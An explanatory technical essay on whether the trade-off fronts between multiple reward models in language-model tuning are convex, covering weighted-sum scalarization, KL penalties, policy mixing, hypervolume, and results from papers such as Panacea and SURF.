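# Are the trade-off fronts between language model rewards convex?

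## What a trade-off front is and when weighted sums can reach all of it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, then tune it so that its responses score well on qualities people want, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity or humor. Tuning requires grading far more responses than people could grade by hand, so developers train reward models to imitate human judgment, which they do imperfectly. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for one quality.

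Tuning on that number alone tends to push a model toward strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the tuned model for straying from the model they started with, the reference model. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, a paper on fitting one model to many preferences, write the objective for quality *i* as

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_i(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

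where *x* is a prompt, *y* a response drawn from the policy π, and *r<sub>i</sub>* the reward model's score. The last term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they part, and β sets the price.

The simplest way to tune for several rewards at once is to maximize a weighted sum of the *J<sub>i</sub>*, using linear weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Because they sum to one, the penalty counts exactly once in the total, whatever the weights are. Someone who wants a mostly harmless and slightly funny assistant might try 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for humor. Whether every worthwhile compromise can be reached with some choice of weights depends on the shape of the trade-off front.

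### The attainable set and its edge

With two rewards, each policy has an average score on each, taken over many prompts and the policy's own random choices. These two averages give the policy's position on a chart, and the attainable set contains every point that some allowed policy reaches. The allowed policies may be all those within a certain KL distance of the reference model, or only the models that one training procedure can produce. The attainable set for the narrower class can have a quite different shape.

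One point dominates another if it is at least as high on both rewards and strictly higher on one. The trade-off front, or Pareto front, is the set of attainable points that no other attainable point dominates. Along the front, one reward can rise only if the other falls.

Papers use conflicting terms for the shape of this curve. Zhong and colleagues call a front that bulges outward, away from the origin, "convex". *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), which studies classifiers that trade profit against welfare, calls the same shape "concave". Both usages are defensible, because the region under the curve is a convex set, while the curve itself, read as the highest welfare available at each level of profit, is the graph of a concave function. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), Hayes and colleagues also maximize, but they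 use "concave" for the parts that sag inward. When engineers minimize their objectives instead, a good front bows toward the origin.

From here on, rewards are always maximized, and a front is convex if it bounds a convex attainable set, so it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The exact condition for weighted sums to reach the whole front is slightly weaker, and a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, gives it. Translated to rewards, if the attainable set becomes convex once we add every point that some attainable point dominates, then for each attainable point that no alternative beats on all rewards at once, some linear weights make that point optimal. Dents on the lower-left side of the attainable set, where rewards are low, therefore don't affect the result.

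### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third response is on the front because each of the others scores lower than it on one reward. It is also the only sensible choice for a user who wants some of both qualities.

If the first reward has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums of the three responses are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. The larger of *w* and 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the third response never has the highest sum. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory", meaning that a high enough score on one reward can make up for a zero on the other.

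Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain weighted sums geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The weights set the slope of a straight line, or of a plane when there are more than two rewards. Maximizing the weighted sum selects the point where this line, moved in from the far upper right, first touches the attainable set. The line can touch the front where it bulges outward, but it can't reach the points inside a dent because it touches the front on either side first. If the whole front curves inward, weighted sums can reach only its two ends, as Emmerich and Deutz (2024) point out in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*.

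A point on the front is supported if it maximizes the weighted sum for some linear weights, and unsupported otherwise. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on choosing trade-offs by conversation, uses the same terms. Some definitions require strictly positive weights, including the one in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues, 2019). This matters only at the ends of a front, where a weight of zero can also select a point that isn't on the front. For example, if a developer puts all the weight on helpfulness, two equally helpful models get the same weighted sum even if one is funnier.

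If the model chooses between the first two responses by a coin toss, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5). That beats (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards, so the third response is no longer on the front. Language models do randomize, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the same distinction. Among randomizing policies, linear weights can reach every policy that no other beats on all rewards at once, because mixing policies fills in every dent in the front. Among deterministic policies, they can miss some.

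A coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5) over many conversations, but any one reader receives (1, 0) or (0, 1). A reader whose satisfaction equals the lower of the two scores gets 0 either way, and would be better off with the (0.4, 0.4) response. Hayes and colleagues distinguish users whose utility depends on the average over many runs from users whose utility depends on a single outcome, such as patients, who would probably object to a random choice between medicines. Unless utility is linear, whether the coin toss is a real option depends on which kind of user is involved, and a chart of average rewards doesn't show that.

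### The chord test and the hull gap

Experiments on real models measure only a few points in the attainable set. The chord test checks whether one of these points lies above or below the straight line through two others (or the plane through three, for three rewards). Points on the line between the two models show the average rewards a developer can get, without training another model, by sending each query to one of the two at random.

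*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) tested a method for deciding which of two models should choose the answer to a prompt. The Primary model scored answers for helpfulness and ignored policy concerns, while the Guardian model handled safety. The experiment used 3,552 prompts, each with two candidate answers, from a safety dataset on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly. Averaged over 30 trials, every setting of the method did better than the line of trade-offs produced by routing prompts randomly between the two models.

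Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, applied the same test to language models tuned on different rewards. They averaged the parameters of two specialized models in varying proportions and found that the resulting front lay above the line between the two. Their formal hypothesis is stricter, since it requires an equal blend to score at least the average of the two models' scores on *each* reward. For example, if the two models score (1, 0) and (0, 1), an equal blend that scores (0.9, 0.3) lies well above the line but fails the hypothesis because 0.3 is less than 0.5.

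Passing against the two ends is also weaker than it looks. Take measured points at (0, 1), (0.5, 0.8), (0.75, 0.3) and (1, 0). Both middle points clear the line between the ends. But (0.75, 0.3) lies below the line from (0.5, 0.8) to (1, 0), so the front dips there. To catch such cases one has to compare each point with every possible mixture of the others, and that is the hull gap. The idea comes from a standard definition, given for instance in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), of the policies that no mixture of other policies dominates. For a measured point *v* and other measured points *v<sub>j</sub>*,

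$$h(v) = \max_{\lambda}\;\min_i\;\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j v_{j,i} - v_i\Big)$$

where the λ<sub>j</sub> are mixing probabilities and *i* runs over the rewards. In words, *h* is the largest amount by which some mixture beats the point on every reward at once. If it is positive, it is the hull gap; if it is zero or negative, the gap is zero. The (0.4, 0.4) response has a gap of 0.1, and the point at (0.75, 0.3) has one of about 0.04. Stretching an axis changes the size of the gap without changing its sign, so gaps are comparable only after the rewards share a scale.

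### What linear weights cost a user

A gap in the geometry need not hurt anybody. For a user with utility function *U* over reward combinations, the loss from linear weights is the utility of the best point on the front minus the utility of the best supported point:

$$L(U) = \max_{v \,\in\, \text{front}} U(v) \;-\; \max_{v \,\in\, \text{supported}} U(v)$$

A user whose utility is a weighted sum loses nothing, by definition. In the three-response example without coin tosses, a user who cares about the lower of the two scores loses 0.4. Hayes and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the maximal utility loss, which is the largest loss across a class of users. They note that the true front is rarely available for the calculation and suggest using the pooled solutions of all the compared methods instead.

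The hull gap is a poor guide to this loss. Bazgan and colleagues construct a family of examples, one of which has points at (100, 0.5), (0.5, 100) and (50, 50). The third point is only just unsupported: a coin toss between the other two averages (50.25, 50.25), so the hull gap is 0.25. Yet a user who needs both qualities in a single response, and can only have a supported point, gets 0.5 instead of 50 on one of them. In other members of the family, with larger numbers in place of 100, this loss grows without limit. (If the aim is instead to minimize two positive quantities, the loss is limited, because every point is within a factor of about two of a supported point.) The hull gap and the user's loss can even move in opposite directions. Lowering the third response in the earlier example from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.1) raises its hull gap from 0.1 to 0.4 but reduces the user's loss from 0.4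 to 0.1, because the missed option is worth less.

### Three questions that often merge

The claim that linear weights fail on a front can describe several problems with different remedies. The front may not be convex, it may be convex but too flat for the weights to select particular points along it, or the training method may never have reached it.

Convexity is a property of the set of reward combinations that policies can attain, and it has little to do with how difficult the optimization is. Lu and colleagues correctly write that fixed linear weights provably fail "to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". They also argue that online training makes the mapping from a model's parameters to its rewards highly non-convex. That may well make good policies harder to find, but it doesn't change which reward combinations are attainable. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) give a counterexample in *SURF*.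 Their reinforcement-learning problem has a KL penalty and is generally non-convex in the policy, but it becomes strongly convex when rewritten in terms of how often each situation and action occur together. Under their conditions, linear weights reach the entire front.

Even a convex front can cause serious problems if it is flat. In the extreme case, the front is a straight line. The same weights support every point on it, so an optimizer given those weights may return any of them, and the slightest change in the weights makes it return one of the endpoints. The user's loss is zero by the definition above, but in practice the user can't select a particular compromise by setting the weights.

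When a front bulges only slightly, a narrow range of weights covers all its intermediate points. For example, if the second reward is 1 − *r* + 0.1*r*(1 − *r*) when the first is *r*, the front rises at most 0.025 above the straight line between its ends. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero shows that the intermediate points all require a weight on the first reward between about 0.474 and 0.524. A researcher who tries eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 will get one end five times, the other end five times and the middle once. The chart will look like evidence of a dent, although the front is convex throughout.

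Jiang and colleagues describe how changing the weight steadily moves a point along the front at an uneven speed. They define that speed as how far the combination of rewards moves per unit change in weight, and they choose weights that space the resulting points equally along the curve. Their method assumes the front is curved enough for every point to have its own weight. Rame and colleagues conclude that training on weighted rewards needs a fine grid of weights, with a separate model for practically every preference.

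A training method may also fail to reach the front. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications the true front is unknown and can be defined only relative to a training procedure. Better data, a better starting model or different settings could push every point outward. So when a model in the middle falls below the line between two specialized models, its training may simply have stopped short. Random routing between the specialized models counts as a policy in the broad sense, and it beats the middle model, so the middle model cannot be on the front of all policies. It may still be the best single model that the procedure can produce. Ceyhan similarly points out that the highest utility a user can obtain depends on which ways of combining objectives are available and on how well the solver handles each one.

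### Why hypervolume does not help

Many papers summarize a measured front in one number, its hypervolume. For two rewards, this is the area of the region that the measured points dominate, down to a reference point that the evaluator picks. Larger is better, so hypervolume is useful for ranking methods, but it provides almost no evidence about the front's shape.

Fronts with different shapes can have the same hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), the points (0, 1), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 0), which bulge outward, have a hypervolume of 0.40, and so do the points (0.2, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (1, 0.2), which sag in the middle. A method can also increase hypervolume without finding anything useful. In the three-response example, the two extreme responses have a hypervolume of zero, and adding (0.4, 0.4) raises it to 0.16, although choosing between the two extremes by coin toss would give a higher average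 on both rewards. Hayes and colleagues reject hypervolume for users with linear utilities because points in a sagging region add volume without adding utility.

The choice of reference point can also reverse a ranking. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) compares two sets of solutions to a problem with two costs. One set contains the two ends, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains four points between them. With the reference point at (6, 6), the inner points score higher, 19 to 11, but with it at (11, 11), the ends score higher, 96 to 94. The two sets have the same shape, since all six points lie on one straight line.

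Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced which point, so a front where a tiny change in the weights moves the result from one end to the other can score as well as one where the result changes smoothly. And without the hypervolume of the true front, we can't measure how far a method falls short of it. Rame and colleagues compared blended models with models trained on weighted rewards, using a version of hypervolume that takes the area on the far side of the curve, so lower is better. They reported 0.367 for blended models against 0.340 for trained ones on news summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts. The two methods scored close to each other, but both could be well short of the best attainable trade-off.

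## What theory predicts about the shape of the front

If a developer can choose any policy, the front for average rewards is convex. This follows almost directly from the fact that an average is linear in the probabilities. The KL penalty, models that can't represent every policy, and charts that omit the penalty all complicate this result.

### Mixing two policies

Write *R<sub>i</sub>*(π) for the average of reward *i* under the policy π, with no penalty subtracted:

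$$R_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

The scores are fixed numbers. Only the probabilities π(*y*|*x*) depend on the policy, and each of them enters the sum to the first power. Now let a third policy π′ toss a weighted coin before each response, following π<sub>a</sub> with probability α and π<sub>b</sub> otherwise. It gives each response the probability απ<sub>a</sub>(*y*|*x*) + (1 − α)π<sub>b</sub>(*y*|*x*), and substituting this into the sum yields, for every reward,

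$$R_i(\pi') = \alpha R_i(\pi_a) + (1-\alpha) R_i(\pi_b)$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, π′ traces the straight segment between the two policies' points on the chart. Every point on a segment between two attainable points is therefore attainable, so the set of attainable points is convex.

If the attainable set is convex, every point *v* on the front maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards. With two rewards, no attainable point is higher than *v* on both, so the attainable set doesn't overlap the open quadrant above and to the right of *v*. Both sets are convex, so a straight line through *v* separates them. The line can't cut into the quadrant, so it slopes downward or is horizontal or vertical. Its coefficients are therefore non-negative, and rescaling them to sum to one gives weights for which no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than *v*. With more rewards, a plane replaces the line.

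This argument allows a weight of zero, and some front points can't be reached without one. On a front shaped like a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the endpoint (1, 0) maximizes the weighted sum only when the weights are (1, 0). So linear weights reach every front point at least weakly, meaning that each point maximizes the weighted sum for some weights but may tie with worse points.

A single language model can, in principle, imitate the coin toss, even though it writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. After any partial response, the mixture's next-token probabilities are an average of the two models' probabilities, weighted by α and 1 − α and by how likely each model was to have written the text so far. These weights shift as the response grows, and if the two models write very differently, nearly all the weight falls on one of them after a few tokens. Blending next-token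 predictions in fixed proportions produces a different policy, which the proof above doesn't cover.

### Decisions in several steps

Reinforcement learning theorists usually work with Markov decision processes, in which each action earns rewards and also affects which situation, or state, comes next. Averaging two policies state by state in such a process doesn't average their rewards. Suppose an agent makes two turns and earns 1 if both are to the left. Always turning left earns 1 and never turning left earns 0, but turning left with probability one half at each step earns 0.25 on average. The agent would average 0.5 if it tossed a coin once at the start to choose between always and never turning left.

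The proof in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* handles this by changing variables. Let θ<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*), the policy's occupancy measure, be the probability that at step *h* the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. The expected total reward is the sum of θ<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) times the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in θ. The entries of θ must be non-negative, match the starting state and conserve probability from each step to the next. With finitely many states and actions, these are finitely many linear constraints, so the possible θ form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Every θ in it comes from some policy, which can be recovered by dividing θ<sub>h</sub>(*s*, *a*) by the total probability of being in *s* at step *h*. The attainable set is a linear image of this polytope, so it is a convex polytope too. On such a set, strictly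 positive weights are enough to reach the entire front.

Similar results hold for agents that run forever. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), policies that use the same rule at all times attain every combination of long-term returns that more complicated policies attain. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) covers long-run average costs, assuming finitely many states and actions and that every fixed rule leads to a single recurring group of states. Under these assumptions, every corner of the attainable set comes from a deterministic policy. The policies at neighboring corners choose different actions in exactly one state, and randomizing in that state produces the whole edge between the corners.

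Luo and Pappas also show that if utility strictly improves with each of *K* averages, some mixture of at most *K* deterministic policies from the front is optimal, even when the utility is nonlinear. Optimizing with linear weights finds the corners of the front, so a user whose loss, as defined earlier, depends on the averages of two rewards needs at most two of the resulting policies, choosing between them at random.

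Without the coin, linear weights can miss part of the front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gives an example with four actions, whose rewards are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). The third is worse than the fourth on both rewards, and the other three are on the front. With weight λ on the first reward, the fourth action's weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.35λ. The second action beats this whenever λ is at most 0.5, and the first beats it whenever λ is larger. No weights select the fourth action, although its hull gap is only 0.025. (Choosing the first action with probability 0.35 and the second otherwise averages (0.675, 0.325).)

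*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies fairness using concave welfare functions, which give more weight to whichever objective is doing worse. It concludes that a search restricted to deterministic policies can miss the best solution under these functions.

### Panacea's theorem

Language model training usually includes the KL penalty, which isn't linear in the policy. The theorem in *Panacea* covers this case. Zhong and colleagues prove that their method recovers the entire front with linear weights, for almost every choice of weights, under two assumptions:

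1. For any weights, the model that the method produces maximizes the weighted objective exactly.
2. The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

Their proof starts from the second assumption, by which the model can represent a coin toss between any two policies. They argue from this that the attainable set is convex, then apply the separating-line argument to show that each point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. Finally, they train one model on randomly drawn weights. If the model missed the optimum for a range of weights that had a positive probability of being drawn, its average score could still rise, which contradicts the first assumption.

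The second step contains a mistake, although the conclusion survives for penalized rewards. The proof states that a coin toss between two policies earns exactly the average of their penalized rewards, as if the penalty were charged after seeing how the coin landed. But the KL penalty compares the mixture's overall response probabilities with the reference model's, and those probabilities don't record the coin. The terms involving the reference model cancel, leaving

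$$J_i(\pi') - \big[\alpha J_i(\pi_a) + (1-\alpha)J_i(\pi_b)\big] = \beta\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_a\|\pi') + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_b\|\pi')\big]$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the mixture scores at least the average. The excess over the average is the same for every reward and never exceeds about 0.69β. Adding the points that attainable points dominate therefore makes the attainable set convex, which, as noted earlier, is all that using linear weights requires.

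Zhong and colleagues apply the same lemma to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Here the two policies must be combined differently, because choosing between them by coin toss can score below the average of their scores. One can instead multiply their probabilities, raised to the powers α and 1 − α, and rescale the result to sum to one. The new policy scores at least the average, weighted by α and 1 − α, because DPO's objective depends only on differences between log-probabilities and is concave in them.

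The assumptions seem harder to satisfy than the Panacea paper claims. Panacea trains only a small update to each layer, of rank eight plus the number of rewards, and feeds the reward weights in through that update. (The rank limits how many independent directions of change the update can contain.) Such a model can't represent every distribution over responses. Still, in the paper's preliminary experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, an update of rank four performed about as well as retraining all the parameters, so the restriction may matter little in practice. The first assumption also fails if training stops even slightly short of the optimum, as all training of this kind does.

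### Hidden convexity

Jiang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way in *SURF*, published in May 2026. They assume that a one-to-one change of variables turns each objective into a strongly convex function, meaning one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Convexity is the favorable case here because they minimize the objectives. Under this assumption, each set of weights has exactly one solution, which is on the front, and every point on the front is the solution for some set of weights.

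For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the new variables are the occupancy measures again. The reward part is linear in them, as before, and the penalty adds the curvature. The change of variables works in both directions only if the agent visits every state with at least some minimum probability, since otherwise the occupancy measure contains no information about what the policy would do in the missing states. For a language model that treats each partial response as a state, this minimum would be absurdly small. The difficulty disappears if one treats a complete response as a single action. Then the policy's response probabilities are themselves the occupancy measure, and the solution for weight *w* on the first reward has a simple form:

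$$\pi_w(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward. The factor grows faster when β is smaller.

The single-action case also gives a formula for how fast the point moves along the front as the weight changes. For one prompt, the speed is

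$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1 - r_2)$$

where the variance is over the tuned model's own responses. The point moves quickly while the model still produces a mix of responses that favor one reward or the other. It nearly stops once the model has settled on one kind. With a very small β, the model sits at one compromise over a wide range of weights and then jumps to another, even though the front has no dent.

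### Does a complicated network imply a dented front?

The front can be convex even when rewards depend on a network's parameters in a highly non-convex way. Suppose a model with one parameter *t* chooses between two responses, scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), and picks the first with probability sin²(*t*). Its average rewards, sin²(*t*) and cos²(*t*), oscillate as *t* changes but always sum to one, so the front is the straight line between the two responses' scores. Replacing sin²(*t*) with any other function that takes every value from 0 to 1 would give the same front.

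### What happens when charts leave out the penalty

The results of Zhong and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues concern rewards net of the KL penalty. Most papers plot the rewards alone. Panacea's own experiments with reward models do so, which means that the convex fronts they report don't directly test the theorem. (*SURF* reports its language model results both ways.)

Leaving out the penalty would be harmless if all the plotted models had the same KL budget. If two policies are each within a KL distance *K* of the reference model, a policy that picks between them at random is too, and its expected rewards are a weighted average of theirs. The attainable set for a fixed budget is therefore convex. But developers usually fix β and let the distance vary with the reward weights. Each model on the chart may then be optimal for its own distance without the curve through them being the edge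 of any single attainable set.

A case with exact formulas shows how much this matters. The calculation is this text's own and not a published result. Suppose that for responses drawn from the reference model, the two rewards follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by an exponential of a weighted sum shifts its mean and leaves its covariance unchanged. With **w** for the vector of weights, the tuned model's average rewards and KL distance are

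$$R(\mathbf{w}) = \mu + \frac{\Sigma \mathbf{w}}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}{2\beta^2}$$

At fixed β the average rewards are linear in the weights, so the plotted front is a straight line. If the developer instead adjusts β for each set of weights so that every model has the same KL distance *K*, the points satisfy

$$(R-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (R-\mu) = 2K$$

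which is the equation of an ellipse around the reference model. The front is the part of it that faces the upper right.

Suppose two rewards each have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is −0.5, and β = 1. Putting all the weight on one reward gives average rewards of (1, −0.5) or (−0.5, 1), each at a KL distance of 0.5. Equal weights give (0.25, 0.25), the midpoint between those two points, but at a KL distance of only 0.125, because the two rewards partly cancel in the weighted sum. Halving β raises the equal-weight model's KL distance to 0.5, and its average rewards are then (0.5, 0.5).

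| What the chart shows | Ends | Middle model | Halfway between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards net of the penalty, β = 1 | (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5) | (0.125, 0.125) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Rewards alone, β = 1 | (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Rewards alone, KL = 0.5 | (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The first two rows describe the same three models. One chart shows a strong outward bulge and the other shows none.

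The straight line in the second row is also less of a problem for developers than the flat fronts discussed earlier. Here, varying the weights spreads the points evenly along the line, because the optimizer maximizes the net rewards, whose front is curved.

Different prompts will have different means and covariances, but averaging the formula over prompts still gives a straight line. For other reward distributions the line is only a first approximation, good when β is large and tuning changes the model little. How the curve bends beyond that depends on skewness. Differentiating the average rewards twice with respect to *w* gives, for a single prompt,

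$$\frac{d^2R_i}{dw^2} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\!\big[(r_i - R_i)(d - \bar d)^2\big], \qquad d = r_1 - r_2$$

where *d̄* is the average of *d*. If this is positive for both rewards, the curve sags. That happens when the responses with the most lopsided scores also tend to score above average on each reward.

The sag can be large. Suppose the reference model gives a bland response scoring (0, 0) 98% of the time, a response scoring (1, 0) 1% of the time and one scoring (0, 1) 1% of the time. With β at about 0.217, tuning on the first reward alone makes the response that scores on it 100 times more likely relative to the bland one, which gives average scores of about (0.50, 0.01). Tuning on the second reward alone gives the reverse, about (0.01, 0.50). With equal weights, both good responses become only 10 times more likely relative to the bland one, and the averages are about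 (0.08, 0.08), far below the (0.25, 0.25) halfway between the ends. After subtracting the penalty, however, the equal-weight model scores about 0.04 on each reward, compared with −0.10 halfway between the ends. The theorem's front therefore bulges outward because it includes the penalty, even though the published chart, which leaves the penalty out, would show a deep dent.

Linear weights can still reach that halfway point in this example. Equal weights with β lowered to about 0.13 give (0.25, 0.25) at a KL distance of 1.30, compared with 1.63 at each end. A researcher who finds a dent in a chart of rewards alone should therefore check the KL distances, or vary β, before attributing the dent to the weighted sum.

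### What can break convexity

The mixing proof requires a model that can represent the mixture. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) examines what happens when the model is too small, using linear networks with one layer shared by all tasks and a separate output for each, measured by squared error. If the shared layer is wide enough, one network is best at every task, so the front is a single point. If the layer is narrower than the number of tasks, the attainable errors form several surfaces joined together. In an example with three tasks and a shared layer of width one, the most balanced solution on the front lies where these surfaces meet, and minimizing a weighted sum of the errors cannot find it, whatever the weights.

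This connects fairly directly to mixing, since averaging the predictions of two such networks would give errors no worse than the average of their errors. But a network generally needs a wider shared layer than either of them has to produce the averaged predictions.

The same thing can happen to a model that writes text. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each A or B, and one reward model gives 1 only for AA while the other gives 1 only for BB. If a model picks each token independently, choosing A with probability *q*, its average rewards are *q*² and (1 − *q*)², so *q* = 0.5 gives (0.25, 0.25). Every setting between the extremes lies below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and linear weights find only the two ends. A model that conditions its second token on its first could write AA half the time and BB the other half, averaging (0.5, 0.5). Real language models condition on earlier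 tokens, so a dent this severe would be surprising. A milder one might appear when a small update has to serve many conflicting rewards.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness that the proof relies on. A model that decodes greedily always writes the most probable token, so it is a deterministic policy. If a tuned model assigns 60% and 40% to two responses that begin with different tokens, greedy decoding always produces the 60% response. For a single prompt, the attainable set therefore consists of separate points, as in the four-action example.

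Incomplete training leaves the attainable set convex but puts the measured points inside it. Charts of rewards alone are especially sensitive to this because the front on them may be straight, so even a small shortfall can put a point below the line between its neighbors. In the Gaussian example, if the two end models train fully but the middle one covers only 80% of its path from the reference model, the middle model lands at (0.2, 0.2). This is below the line between the ends, so it fails the chord test. On the chart that includes the penalty, its net reward falls only from 0.125 to 0.12 on each axis and is still far above the line.

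### Averaging over many prompts

A model that never randomizes still has an almost convex attainable set if each reward is averaged over many prompts and the model can choose its response to each prompt separately. For example, each prompt might have the three responses scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With one prompt, the best balanced score is (0.4, 0.4). With two, the model can give the first response to one prompt and the second response to the other, for an average of (0.5, 0.5). With three, it can use each response once and average about (0.47, 0.47). In general, the best balanced average is (0.5, 0.5) for an even number of prompts and falls short of that by 0.1/*n* on each reward for an odd number *n*.

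The Shapley–Folkman theorem extends this to prompts that all differ. Each prompt has a set of reward combinations, one for each possible response. A policy that picks one response per prompt gets a total reward that is the sum of one element from each set, and the set of all such totals is called the Minkowski sum. In the version of the theorem given in *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024), any total that randomizing policies can reach with *d* rewards can also be reached by randomizing on at most *d* of the *n* prompts and picking a single response on each of the others.

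With two rewards and 1,000 prompts, the coin matters on at most two prompts. If scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing those coin tosses with definite choices changes each average by at most 2/1,000, or 0.002. This bound is looser with more rewards or fewer prompts. With ten rewards and 50 prompts, it is 10/50, or 0.2.

The economist Ross Starr first published the theorem in 1969. *Shapley-Folkman-type Theorem for Integrally Convex Sets* (2023) distinguishes it from the bound Starr derived from it, which limits how far a Minkowski sum can be from convex. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) notes that averages become nearly convex for fairly small *n*, as long as the sets stay bounded and the number of dimensions doesn't grow. The dents in the sum can remain, but they stop growing, so dividing by *n* shrinks them. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026)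 proves that the gap in the sum itself also vanishes if enough of the sets satisfy a local smoothness condition. The finite lists of separate responses that greedy decoding offers have no such smoothness, so the older result about averages applies to them.

Having many prompts can remove a dent in the front only if the model can treat them differently. The limited model that writes A with probability *q* keeps its dent even on a million prompts if *q* must be the same on each. If *q* can vary, the model can avoid the dent by writing AA on half the prompts and BB on the rest.

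Variety among prompts also helps linear weights produce points spread along the front. If all prompts were identical, a greedy model tuned with linear weights would switch its response to all of them at the same weight, jumping from one end of the front to the other. With real prompts, the responses switch at different weights, so the average rewards move in many small steps. A small weight on harmlessness may be enough to change the response to a request with an obvious safe answer, while a more ambiguous request needs a larger one.

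If the model can adapt to each prompt, greedy decoding alone should therefore cause almost no visible dent in the front on a benchmark with thousands of prompts and a handful of rewards. A visible dent is more likely to come from limited capacity, uneven training or comparing models at different KL distances.

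## Fronts measured by training models for different weights

The most direct way to measure a trade-off front is to pick several sets of linear weights, train a model for each, and plot the average rewards. Each point requires a full training run, so many researchers instead train a single model that takes the weights as input.

With exact training, neither design can put a point inside a dent in the front, because linear weights select only supported points. The dent appears as a gap between the trained models. In *SURF*, Jiang and colleagues show this on two test problems whose fronts curve inward along their whole length. With 16 evenly spaced weights on each problem, linear weighting found only the two ends of the front. Tchebycheff scalarization, which improves whichever objective is furthest below its ideal value after weighting, found 16 different points.

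A row of points that bulges outward is therefore weak evidence that the front is convex. It is more informative if the points leave no large gaps, or if a method that can reach inward-curving parts of the front finds nothing better in those gaps. This applies to rewards minus the KL penalty, because a plot of rewards alone can curve inward even when training is exact.

Net rewards can also be used to check the training, by comparing the weighted sums of all the models in the experiment under the weights used to train one of them. If another model scores higher than the one trained for those weights, training did not find the best model for them, whatever the shape of the front.

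### Panacea on helpfulness and harmlessness

Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmless. They started from 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 models they had tuned only to follow instructions. Released chat models were unsuitable because their safety training makes them hard to steer toward helping with hazardous requests. The researchers evaluated the trained model at 11 weights, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness in steps of 0.1.

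With reinforcement learning on reward-model scores, Panacea's hypervolume was 915 on Llama 1 and 840 on Llama 2, against 517 and 519 for interpolating the parameters of two specialized models. The Panacea paper repeated the Llama 2 experiment with three random seeds and describes the fronts as smooth and convex each time, judging by eye rather than with a chord test or hull gap. The hypervolumes are large partly because the paper multiplied the reward models' scores by five, which multiplies any two-reward hypervolume by 25. This rescaling also weakens the KL penalty. The paper's β of 0.02 has the same effect as 0.004 on the original scores, so the tuned models could move far from the reference model.

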